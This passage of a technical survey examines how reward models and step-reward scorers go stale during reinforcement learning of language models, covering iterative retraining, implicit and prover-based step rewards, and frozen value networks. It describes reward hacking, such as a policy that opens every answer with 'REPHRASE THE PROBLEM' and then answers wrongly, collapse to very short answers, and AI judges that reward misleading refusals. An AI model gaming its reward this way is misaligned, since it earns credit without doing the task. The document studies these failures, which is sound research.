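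Most methods gained little after the third round. One reason is that the gap between the proxy and gold scores had already narrowed, which left less to correct. The pool also grew by a smaller proportion each round, doubling in the second but growing by only a third in the fourth. Finally, policies that restarted each round had the same 6,000 steps to improve, however good the reward model had become.

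Sampling may also limit this approach. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that if the policy gives the best answer a very small probability, sampling from that policy may never produce it. Annotators then can't label that answer, and retraining keeps refining the reward model's scores for answers the policy already writes.

### Why an overoptimised policy often fails to recover

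Continuing from the latest policy reuses the computation already spent on it, but it worked badly. With equally sampled comparisons, policies that restarted from the original model improved every round, while those that continued from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Interpolating between old and new parameters helped on average but did not improve the worst seeds enough to fix them.

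Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long optimisation, the policy writes nearly the same answer every time. Even a better reward model gives those answers similar scores, and the theory of reward variance predicts slow learning when scores vary little.

The loop could make this worse because both answers in a pair come from the same policy, and Bradley-Terry training determines only the difference between their scores. If every new answer uses the same trick, the new labels rank versions of the trick against each other but never against an earlier answer that doesn't use it. Labelling some pairs that mix old and new answers would supply that comparison.

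Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design. To measure it, Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance and compared their distributions. The distributions diverged at high KL in all four rounds, fastest in the first. This measure can miss errors, since two scorers can produce the same distribution of scores while ranking the answers differently.

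More rounds are also not guaranteed to reach the ideal end point, a *stable* reward model that retraining reproduces after the policy has optimised against it. A known theorem shows steady convergence to such a point, but it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO doesn't generally meet this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different answer the best one.

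### How retraining can reinforce an error

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* points out that the policy determines which answers the next reward model learns from, an influence that ordinary training ignores. If the policy exploits an error in the reward model, its answers fill the next training set, and a reward model too simple to represent the true reward may keep the error or make it worse.

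The paper derives the reward that a policy would maximise if it took retraining into account:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the *influence* of an answer, which is how the reward model's parameters would move if the answer had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's average score. The extra term therefore measures how labelling this answer changes the average score across all the policy's answers.

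In the earlier length example, the true reward for an answer of $\ell$ hundred words is $(6\ell-\ell^2)/3$, and the reward model is a straight line, $r=w\ell$. If the policy writes 100 or 200 words equally often and the developers fit the line to the true scores of these answers, $w=1.4$. The reward model then gives 7.0 to a 500-word answer whose true reward is 1.7. Labelling such an answer would lower the slope and with it every other score, so the extra term is −16 and the adjusted reward is −9. For a 200-word answer, the extra term is only −0.16 and the adjusted reward is 2.64. Training on the adjusted rewards therefore doesn't push the policy toward 500-word answers.

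This calculation uses the true reward of the long answer, which a developer wouldn't know before labelling that answer. The paper's method, foresighted policy optimisation, replaces the exact term with an estimate that takes less computation and doesn't need the true reward. The method prevented the collapse in small simulations and in a pipeline with Llama-3.2-1B.

### Step rewards that learn from each new batch

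For step-level rewards, asking people to judge each step of every new answer would cost far more than asking which of two answers is better. PRIME, the method of Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoids this by refitting a log-ratio reward to outcome labels alone. A program marks each finished answer as right or wrong, $r_o=1$ or 0, and the trainer updates the reward network $\pi_\phi$ to reduce

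$$-\,r_o\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big)-(1-r_o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big),\qquad r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

With $\beta=0.05$, as in the experiments, a reward of 1 corresponds to a log-ratio of 20. Over a 400-token answer, that means each token is on average about 5% more likely than under the reference policy. PRIME uses the same ratio for each token as that token's step reward, and adds it to the program's score for the whole answer.

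Cui and colleagues tested the effect of updating a reward network during policy training. They first trained the network on 500,000 extra samples from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. One run then kept it frozen, and another updated it on the policy's answers. They measured how often the network scored a correct answer above a wrong one from the current policy. The frozen network's accuracy started high and declined steadily, while the updated network's accuracy rose. The run with the updated network also had higher training rewards and test accuracy.

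Both runs began with the same network, so comparing them is a fair test of updating. The frozen run still received exact scores for its final answers, which presumably limited the harm from not updating.

A reward network that started as a copy of the policy's fine-tuned model did better than both. Cui and colleagues suggest that this was because it learned only from the policy's own answers, which avoided a mismatch with other models' text. If this copy were frozen, its log-ratio to the identical reference would be zero for every token, and the run would reduce to training on outcomes alone. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks and outcome-only training averaged 36.9%, from a starting point of 28.8%. The 4.1-point gap includes both the benefit of having step rewards and the benefit of keeping them current.

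The choice of reference policy in the denominator mattered much less. Cui and colleagues compared a fixed reference, the initial fine-tuned model, with one that followed the running policy, and the training rewards were similar. PRIME therefore needs to update the learned part of the ratio as the policy changes, but it can keep the reference fixed.

Retraining the reward model on new outcome labels can correct the total reward it gives an answer without correcting how it divides that total among the steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* points out that the model learns to predict the result of a whole answer but then has to score parts of it. If a correct answer has two steps and a total reward of 1, the loss is the same whether the credit goes to the first step or the second.

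iStar, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapts the idea to agents that take many actions. It gives one log-ratio reward to each complete action, including the reasoning before it, and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference. The reward network learns from pairs of better and worse episodes that the current policy has just produced, so both halves of the ratio follow the policy.

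On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, iStar completed 86.5% of tasks, compared with 81.5% for PRIME and 77.4% for RLOO, which uses only outcomes. On a visual box-pushing puzzle, iStar's success rate was 91.7%, compared with 86.3% for RLOO. In hard social role-plays, iStar raised the goal score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, although the paper describes them as 14% and 48%.

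These results support using step rewards for agents, but they don't isolate the effect of keeping those rewards up to date, because no ablation froze the reward network or kept the original policy as the reference. In an ablation with one seed, scoring tokens instead of whole actions reduced WebShop success from 89.1% to 82.0%.

### Measuring step values again under each new policy

AgentPRM, from *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), measures step rewards by running the policy, whereas PRIME and iStar infer them from a ratio of probabilities. The latest policy attempts each task several times, and the trainer averages the final results of all attempts that passed through the same state and action. This average estimates $Q$ for the latest policy. A network learns to predict it, the policy trains on the network's predictions, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

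AgentPRM also moves the KL reference to the previous round's policy. That policy produced the attempts used to train the network, so the network's predictions are most reliable near it. By the third round, the original policy would be a poor reference because the network is no longer fitted to that policy's behaviour.

Choudhury trained Llama3.2-3B on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and tested it on 134 games in unfamiliar settings. InversePRM, a related method, learns from 10,000 expert demonstrations without any signal of whether an attempt succeeded.

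| Round | AgentPRM success | InversePRM success |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 88.1% | – |

Within each AgentPRM round, success levelled off as the policy began to exploit the network, and a new round of measurement let it rise again. The last gain was only three more games out of 134, so it could be noise.

InversePRM trains its network to distinguish expert actions from the policy's own. It pools the policy's actions from every round, much as the best version of Wolf and colleagues' loop pools comparisons. Each record holds a state, an action, the state that followed, and the next action. To keep old records useful, the trainer replaces only the next action, using the latest policy to choose it again. This updates the value being estimated without replaying the game. Plain imitation of the same demonstrations reached only 63.4%,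 and the expert reached 91.0%.

A single round can still go wrong if it collects too little data. With a network fitted to 10,000 attempts, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the predicted reward kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem with several networks trained on different parts of the data, but all their predictions rose together.

In another test with 10,000 attempts, older measurements helped. With fresh estimates alone, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then gave half the weight to advantages measured under a fixed reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time. Training became much steadier, and the success rate reached 82%. The fixed policy's values were out of date, but they were far less noisy because they came from about 70,000 attempts. When a developer can collect only a few new labels, combining them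 with the old ones may be better than discarding the old ones.

### What fresh answers add without fresh labels

Each round of the loop adds both new answers and new judgments of them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where only the answers are new. It compares offline training, which fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons, with online training, which fits a reward model to the same comparisons and uses it to score new answers. In both cases, people provide labels only once.

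Under idealised conditions, the two methods have the same optima. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time. A reward model learns a one-point gap between the answers, and with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy for that reward writes A 73% of the time and B 27%. Offline training treats the policy's log-probabilities as rewards, so the policy learns the same one-point gap, which again gives 73% and 27%. The general proof assumes perfect optimisation and that the reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of rewards. It holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible answers.

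A reward model's information about what people want comes only from its training comparisons, so using it to score new answers can't create new evidence.

In practice, online training still beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size Swamy and colleagues tried. They tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, using the same optimiser, data and starting model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts with fresh answers barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make optimisation easier.

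Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple reward from few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training has to search among all policies. Two further tests support this. When summaries were only two words long, so that writing was about as easy as judging, the online advantage shrank to about 1 point. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, which is hard to learn but easy to satisfy once known, the advantage disappeared.

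The source of the fresh answers also matters. In one experiment, all the labelled pairs came from the fine-tuned starting model. Sampling again from that model gave about the same result as offline training, but sampling from the offline-trained policy gave a further gain.

New human judgments do add evidence, despite the equivalence. But a developer who replaces offline training with the full loop shouldn't credit the whole improvement to the new labels, because a frozen reward model scoring fresh answers would probably have produced some of it.

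### The cost of a round and the risk of AI labels

Pooling needs no extra labels, but training the reward models takes more compute. Over four rounds of 1,000 comparisons each, the reward models train on 10,000 comparisons in total with pooling, and 4,000 if each model uses only the newest. Wolf and colleagues, whose models are tiny by current standards, needed about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor for each seed of the full four-round pipeline, and a further 18 hours to score the results with the gold model.

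Where a program can check answers, a round takes much less work. PRIME reuses correctness marks that the policy update already needs, so the extra computation is running and training the reward network. Cui and colleagues estimate that measuring step values from repeated continuations takes about ten times as many generated answers. For agents that talk to users, every label requires a whole conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) simulates this with four rounds of 400 conversations each, refitting its value estimates to the logged outcomes between deployments.

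Some methods use fewer resources by letting the reward model label its own data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* calls full retraining at every iteration computationally prohibitive. Its method updates only a small part of the network and labels the answer with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Win rates rose by 5 to 8 points on chat prompts and 6 on summaries. Because these labels contain no outside judgment, they repeat any mistake in the reward model's ranking, and the gains must come from using the policy's internal states or from sharper score differences.

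Labels from a separate AI judge do contain one, and developers can collect them in large numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may carry the judge's biases into the reward model. Relabelling makes this worse in one respect, because each round removes errors on which the reward model and the judge disagree, so the errors that still let the policy gain reward without improving are increasingly the judge's own. More rounds, or more labels per round, won't remove those.

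The experiments by Wolf and colleagues can't measure this risk, because the same gold model supplied the labels and graded the policy. The narrowing gap they found shows a reward model learning to match its labeller. If the labeller is an AI judge that approves of misleading refusals, as some did in the experiments with reasoning judges, the same narrowing would mean the reward model had learned to reward them too. A developer can check for this by having people judge a sample of the latest policy's answers in every round and comparing their choices with the judge's.

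## Step rewards computed from a fixed policy's continuations

When a program can check the final answer, a developer can score each step of a solution without human labellers or an AI judge. A fixed policy completes the solution several times from that step, and the step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. This score measures how often the fixed policy succeeds from that step, but the developer uses it to train a different policy.

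### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled maths solutions this way in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and had a third model, LLemma-7B, finish every partial solution eight times. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) and 270,000 to competition problems (MATH).

They considered a *soft* label, which is the share of the eight endings that reach the right answer, and a *hard* label, which is 1 if any ending does and 0 otherwise. They trained their reward model on hard labels, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training. If LLemma-7B succeeds from a given step with probability $q$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^8$, which is 57% at $q=0.1$ and 90% at $q=0.25$. So the reward model learned the success rate of LLemma-7B with eight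 attempts, which is a much stronger policy than LLemma-7B with one.

They then used PPO to train two other models against this frozen reward model, with a reward at the end of each step. The comparison run used a reward model that scored only the finished solution.

| Policy and test | Before training | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
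| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards added a modest 0.8 to 2.4 points, even though neither trained model had written the continuations used to compute them. The rewards therefore measured a different policy from the one being trained, from the first update onward.

### Two parts of the error in a step score

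Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a score in two. Let $r(c)$ be the network's score for a partial solution $c$, $\pi_1$ the policy that wrote the endings, and $\pi_2$ the policy that will now continue from $c$. With $q^{\pi}(c)$ as the true chance that policy $\pi$ succeeds from there,

$$r(c)-q^{\pi_2}(c)=\underbrace{r(c)-q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c)-q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{policy difference}} .$$

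More labels or a better network can reduce the prediction error but not the policy difference, which is the part of the total error that staleness adds.

Qiao and colleagues measured both parts on visual maths problems. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model had errors centred on zero for held-out problems of a familiar kind. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model wrote the endings, the reward model's scores were too high on average, and the excess was larger on an unfamiliar set of problems. That larger excess probably mixes the two parts, because the reward model also predicts less well on unfamiliar problems.

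They were studying a weak model that is not trained and uses the scores to choose between partial solutions. In reinforcement learning the policy usually improves, so a frozen score tends to be too *low*. An equal error on every step would be harmless, because it cancels when the trainer compares steps. In the farm problem, however, the early model's success rates understate the later model's by 0.05 after a guess and by 0.85 after writing equations, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two steps.

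The remedy also depends on the direction of the error. Qiao and colleagues give more weight to the lowest scores in a group of reward models, which makes sense for a weak model. The same weighting would add to the error for a policy that has become stronger than the frozen one. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) takes a more general approach by remeasuring success rates with the model that will use the scores. That model generates eight solutions per validation question and finishes each partial solution eight times. A success rate estimated from eight attempts has a standard error of up to 0.18, and a trainer would have to repeat the measurement as the policy changed.

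Approving a wrong step is a worse error than rejecting a correct one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open reward model recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. The paper attributes this partly to the labels, because even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. Suppose a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and a scorer approves every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. If we pick an approved answer, it will be right about 71% of the time, however many answers we sample. If the scorer instead rejected some right answers but never approved a wrong one, every approved answer would be right, and we would only need more samples to find one.

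### What a separate prover adds

Setlur and colleagues asked which policy should write the endings. Their effective reward for a step is $Q^{\text{current}}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\text{prover}}(s,a)$.

If the prover is the current policy, this becomes $(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\text{current}}(s,a)-\alpha\,V^{\text{current}}(s)$. The last term depends only on the state, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the average update. The average update is then the ordinary one multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which a trainer could get by raising the learning rate.

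This is a statement about averages, and a method that estimates the current policy's own advantages can still reduce noise. VinePPO does so by finishing partial solutions with the current policy. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested it on small graph puzzles, where it needed fewer updates than a method that scored whole answers, though each update took more compute.

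The result implies that if the prover is a frozen copy of the starting policy, its step rewards add nothing new at the first update. They can add something only after the trained policy has drifted away from that copy.

A very weak prover is as uninformative as a very strong one, because it fails regardless of the step before. Setlur and colleagues vary a prover's strength by letting a policy make $K$ attempts and keeping a correct one if there is one. This *best-of-K* prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$, where $q$ is the underlying policy's success probability. The table shows the gap between the prover's success probabilities after a good step and after a bad one, first for a weak underlying policy and then for a strong one.

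| Attempts, $K$ | Gap when $q$ is 0.20 and 0.05 | Gap when $q$ is 0.90 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| 32 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |

A moderate number of attempts makes the difference between the steps much clearer when the policy is weak, but extra attempts hide the difference when the policy is strong.

Experiments by Setlur and colleagues show the same pattern. In one, a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens, and a single number set the prover's strength. Step rewards helped only when that number was between about 8 and 15. At a strength of 10, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective. In another experiment, step scores guided a search over partial solutions by Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For the smallest model, best-of-4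 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The largest model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself.

They also state a theorem about the gain from one small update. At learning rate $\gamma$, the gain is supposed to be at least proportional to

$$\gamma\,\Big(\mathrm{Var}\big[A^{\text{prover}}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\text{prover}}A^{\text{current}}\big]\Big),$$

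taken over the current policy's steps. The first term is large when the prover separates those steps, and the second is positive when the prover and the policy tend to agree about them.

The printed proof reverses a sign partway through, however, and the bound does not hold as stated. Working from the performance difference lemma, the gain from a small update is instead, to first order,

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\big[(A^{\text{current}})^2+A^{\text{prover}}A^{\text{current}}\big].$$

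A prover with high variance may do little at first to raise the policy's success rate. Suppose a task needs two right steps, and the policy gets the first right 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. A prover that always gets the second step right separates right first steps from wrong ones perfectly, with a variance of 0.25. But a policy that masters the first step still succeeds only 1% of the time, up from 0.5%. The main benefit comes later, because the policy now reaches the second step in a solvable position twice as often and so has twice as many chances to learn it. This fits Setlur and colleagues' explanation of their experiments, that step rewards mainly help exploration. The policy must still get the second step right sometimes, or the extra practice will give it no successes to reinforce.

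### Gains that lasted after the prover fell behind

Setlur and colleagues' most important result for staleness comes from their reinforcement learning runs on MATH with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. They trained process advantage verifiers to predict progress under a prover, then froze the verifiers. The provers were the fine-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter models from before reinforcement learning, and both fell behind the trained policy within a few updates.

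The frozen step rewards kept helping anyway. Both models trained with them finished more than 7 points ahead of the same models trained on outcomes alone (the paper's abstract gives the gain as more than 6%). They reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth as many updates. The weaker 2-billion-parameter prover worked better for both models.

This is more informative because the step rewards had a large weight, 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. Most weights between 0.5 and 6 beat outcome-only training. At a weight of 5, the prover's advantage outweighs an opposing advantage from the policy itself if it is more than a fifth as large. In the two-choice problem from the theory of stale values, any weight above 0.875 favoured the wrong method. If training had reversed the prover's rankings on many steps, weights this large should have visibly hurt performance. So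 on these problems, the steps that helped the early model probably still helped the later one, even though its chance of success had changed.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, and a run that changes a model's methods more deeply could reverse more rankings. To achieve the gain, Setlur and colleagues also had to collect over 300,000 scored partial solutions per policy, with 20 endings for each, or about 6 million endings. By comparison, the smaller model's whole training run used 10,000 batches of 32, or about 320,000 answers. The sixfold saving counts only training updates, so a developer would need to reuse the verifier across several runs, or value the higher final accuracy, to justify collecting this much data.

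Setlur and colleagues couldn't run a version in which the prover changed during training. They believe that updating it "should only amplify these benefits", but that depends on how the trainer updates it. Replacing the prover with the current policy would remove the extra signal, for the reason given above. Replacing it with the current policy's best-of-4 version would help while the policy is weak, but once the policy succeeds 90% of the time from a good step and 70% from a bad one, the prover's success rates from those steps differ by only 0.008. A best-of-4 prover built on the early policy would still separate the same two steps by 0.40 if the early policy succeeded from them 20% and 5% of the time. An older prover can therefore be more useful than a newer one, provided it still ranks the steps correctly. Setlur and colleagues list how to choose a good prover for a changing policy as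 an open problem, and suggest training the two together as a game.

The frozen rewards also preserved variety in the model's solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller model trained on step rewards solved over 7% more problems than the one trained on outcomes alone. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model did worse than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning. An outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed solution equally, including good early steps that a step reward can still encourage.

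### Rewarding the success rate itself

In another set of runs, Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage with its raw success rate, $Q^{\text{prover}}$. In several of these runs, the policy learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and restate the question, and it often then gave a wrong answer. For example, when asked to evaluate an expression equal to −12, it restated the problem and answered −2.

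A strong prover can solve the problem just as well after a step that restates it as before. The prover's success rate therefore stays high, and the restatement earns a high reward even though its advantage is close to zero.

The two rewards differ by the prover's value at the current state, which is a baseline, and Setlur and colleagues note that an idealised update is identical under both. In practice, updates are computed from samples. When all the rewards are positive, each update makes whatever the policy just wrote more likely, and only the average over many samples corrects for this. Before that happens, a harmless opening that comes up often can become so likely that the policy rarely produces anything else. In these runs, the policy learned with the baseline and collapsed without it, a larger effect than the noise reduction for which baselines are usually used.

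This failure has little to do with drift, because an up-to-date measurement of a strong prover would also reward the restatement. If a policy pads its answers under step rewards, the developer should check whether the reward is a success rate or a change in success rate before taking new measurements.

### When the policy never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh tested step rewards on a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not solve at all. The input describes a graph in which ten branches, each ten nodes long, leave a central node, and the model must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. They compared four methods: outcome rewards alone, VinePPO, step rewards from a separate prover, and a method that trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right.

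All four failed. The first prover used for the step rewards was a best-of-4 version of the reference policy. It never finished a solution correctly during training, so every advantage was zero. This is unavoidable when the reference policy's success probability $q$ is zero, because best-of-$K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$, which is then zero for any $K$.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two better provers. The first was based on a model that was trained on smaller graphs and solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The second was based on a model that was trained on both sizes and solved about 85%. These provers gave nonzero advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively. Training still failed, and the policy often filled its answers with repeated words or characters. They think the provers were poorly matched to the policy.

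There are two other possible explanations. The provers may have been too strong to show a clear difference between good and bad steps. Both were best-of-4 versions of those models, so they would have solved more than 98% of the graphs if all the graphs were about equally hard. The nonzero advantages could also have been largely noise. VinePPO used three endings per estimate in this study. If the prover's advantages also came from three endings per estimate, two estimates of the same 65% success rate would differ by chance about two times in three.

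The experiment doesn't contradict the gains on MATH, where the policy already solved some of the problems and the step rewards added to a working outcome reward. On the hard graphs, the step reward was the only signal. On easier graphs, with three branches of three nodes, the model started with a success rate of about 20%, and all four methods learned the task, including step rewards from a prover. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own version of the step-reward method because no official code was available, but its success on the easier graphs makes a simple programming error a less likely cause of the failure on the hard ones.

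Adding easier problems did work. When half the training set consisted of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard task from outcome rewards alone. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on larger graphs. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

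### One improvement step from old values

Research on *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of past episodes, provides a separate test of old values. The policy that produced the episodes is called the behaviour policy. A trainer can estimate the behaviour policy's values from these episodes, use them to improve the policy once, and stop. Or the trainer can estimate the improved policy's values from the same episodes, improve it again, and repeat.

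*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) found that a single step of policy improvement, constrained to keep the new policy close to the data, beat the published results of repeated methods on a large part of D4RL, a standard offline RL benchmark. It was also simpler and less sensitive to its settings. The paper attributes the repeated methods' weaker results to poor value estimates, because the data contain little information about what happens under a changed policy and each round of improvement exploits errors in the previous round's values. Repeated improvement did better where the data came from random behaviour and covered the possible states and actions well.

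*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) took a similar approach for problems with a limited set of actions. The method learns the behaviour policy's values and, once deployed, picks the action with the highest value. The paper notes that a single improvement step can't guarantee the best policy in general. In the two-choice problem, one step from the reference values picks method A at 60%, and only a second measurement shows that B is now better.

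A third option is to keep improving the policy but never update the advantages. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) does this, taking many small PPO-style steps with the behaviour policy's original advantages. It reports better results than both a single step and a version that estimated new values from the old data. Here, the error from using stale advantages was smaller than the extrapolation error in the new estimates.

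This argument for stale values is weaker in language-model training. An offline trainer can't try out the new policy, but a developer with an answer checker can have the current model finish partial solutions and measure its success rate directly. The main reason to keep old values is then to save compute, though a well-chosen prover can also provide extra contrast.

Later work attributes less of the improvement to the number of steps than the early comparisons did. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, trained chains of up to four policies on nine simulated movement tasks, anchoring each policy to the one before it instead of to the data, and compared them with a standard method that trains one policy. With a small total step size, one policy and four scored about the same, at 66.6 and 69.1. With a moderate total step size, the single policy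 fell to 41.9, while the chain of four averaged 79.9.

The chain's advantage doesn't seem to come from moving the anchor. When Choi and colleagues anchored all the later policies to the first one, the average score changed by less than a point, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. Part of the advantage may come from the first policy, which also shapes the value estimates in this method. In a longer chain, the first policy takes a smaller step and so stays closer to the data.

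They also ran a version in which the value estimates don't depend on the trained policy, which is closer to the 2021 comparison. Extra steps helped on one dataset of mixed-quality behaviour. On two datasets of expert behaviour, a single step still scored high at a setting where the scores for multiple steps collapsed. Expert data cover a narrow range of actions, so each further step is more likely to lead to actions whose values can't be estimated reliably from the data.

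## Frozen scorers measured throughout a training run

A developer can test a frozen scorer for staleness by using it at intervals during the run to score new answers from the current policy, then comparing those scores with an answer key or a more trusted judge. A single test before training can't replace these repeated checks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, predicted the results of training much worse than their accuracy on prompts like those used in training did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers and notes that almost all the published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In one of those studies, a checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

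### Ranking and calibration

*AUC* measures how well a scorer ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A scorer is *calibrated* if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers it rates 0.8 are correct.

Calibration can slip while ranking holds, even if the scorer treats correct and wrong answers exactly as it did before. Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to 80% of correct answers and to 20% of wrong ones, and gives 0.2 to all the others. It is perfectly calibrated for a policy that is right half the time, but not for a better or worse one:

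| Policy's accuracy | Correct among answers scored 0.8 | Correct among answers scored 0.2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 0.80 |

The scores become too low as the policy improves, and they are too high on problems the policy mostly fails. This may not affect GRPO, because adding the same constant to the scores of all the answers to a problem doesn't change the update. It matters more if the trainer converts the scores to binary rewards, because the best cutoff may change.

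### A value network as the only reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, froze a value network and used it as the only reward. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems for 800 steps, using PPO and an answer checker. The value network learned from 563,200 checked answers to predict whether an answer would be correct. They then took the policy from step 700 and the network from step 800, and trained the policy for another 310 to 378 steps without the checker. They call the method reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), although its reward comes from labels collected earlier.

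After the last token of an answer, there is nothing left to generate, so the network's score there estimates whether the answer is correct. That score can go stale only in the way a reward model's score can. The same network also supplies the baseline at each token.

The raw score favoured short answers. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, its correlation with length was −0.43. Li and colleagues therefore used 512 answers from the starting policy to estimate a correction $b(\ell)$ for an answer of length $\ell$ and to choose a cut-off $\tau$. If $v(x,y)$ is the network's score for the answer, the reward is

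$$\hat r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(x,y)-b(\ell)>\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.5215$, this rule agreed with the checker on 93.4% of the 512 answers. They never refitted it during training.

To test for staleness, they scored 1,024 of the policy's own answers at each of several steps. In the two label-free runs they tested, AUC changed by +0.001 and −0.006 per 100 steps, and neither trend was statistically significant. But the test could have missed a real decline, because the second run's 95% confidence interval extends to about −0.02 per 100 steps, or a fall of about 0.06 over 310 steps.

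The trend test also pooled answers to all the problems, so its AUC partly measures how well the network separates easy problems from hard ones. A reward has to separate good and bad attempts at the *same* problem. When the network read only the first 256 tokens of each answer, its pooled AUC was 0.958, but its AUC within a problem was 0.526, barely better than guessing. On whole answers, the within-problem AUC was about 0.84.

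The best cut-off moved between 0.33 and 0.64 in the healthy runs. At the start, the share of answers the fixed rule rewarded exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, and by step 300 the excess was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The share of correct answers rose by only one or two points over the same period, so roughly two-thirds or more of the increase in reward was error. Using the checker for a random half of the answers reduced the final excess to 1.3 points.

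This error did little visible harm. After 300 steps, the label-free policy averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on true labels and 40.0% for the starting policy. But training on true labels added only 1.8 points, so the policy may have changed too little to be a hard test of a frozen scorer.

The network also had an advantage, because it had learned from 100 steps of training that the starting policy hadn't yet been through. This probably made little difference to how well it ranked answers. When Li and colleagues compared networks from different steps on answers from ten versions of the policy, the within-problem AUC was 0.824 for the step-700 network and 0.837 for the step-800 one. A larger limitation is that they tested only one model, on maths.

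RFPO reduced the GPU-hours needed for a 300-step run from 388 to 281. Preparing the network and the starting policy took 939 GPU-hours, so a developer who needed the preparation only for RFPO would have to do about nine such runs to save as many GPU-hours as the preparation used.

### What happens without the cut-off

When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, without the length correction or cut-off, the policy stopped reasoning. Its answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. That run used an earlier policy and network. With the main policy and network, the uncorrected score shortened answers by 35% in 87 steps.

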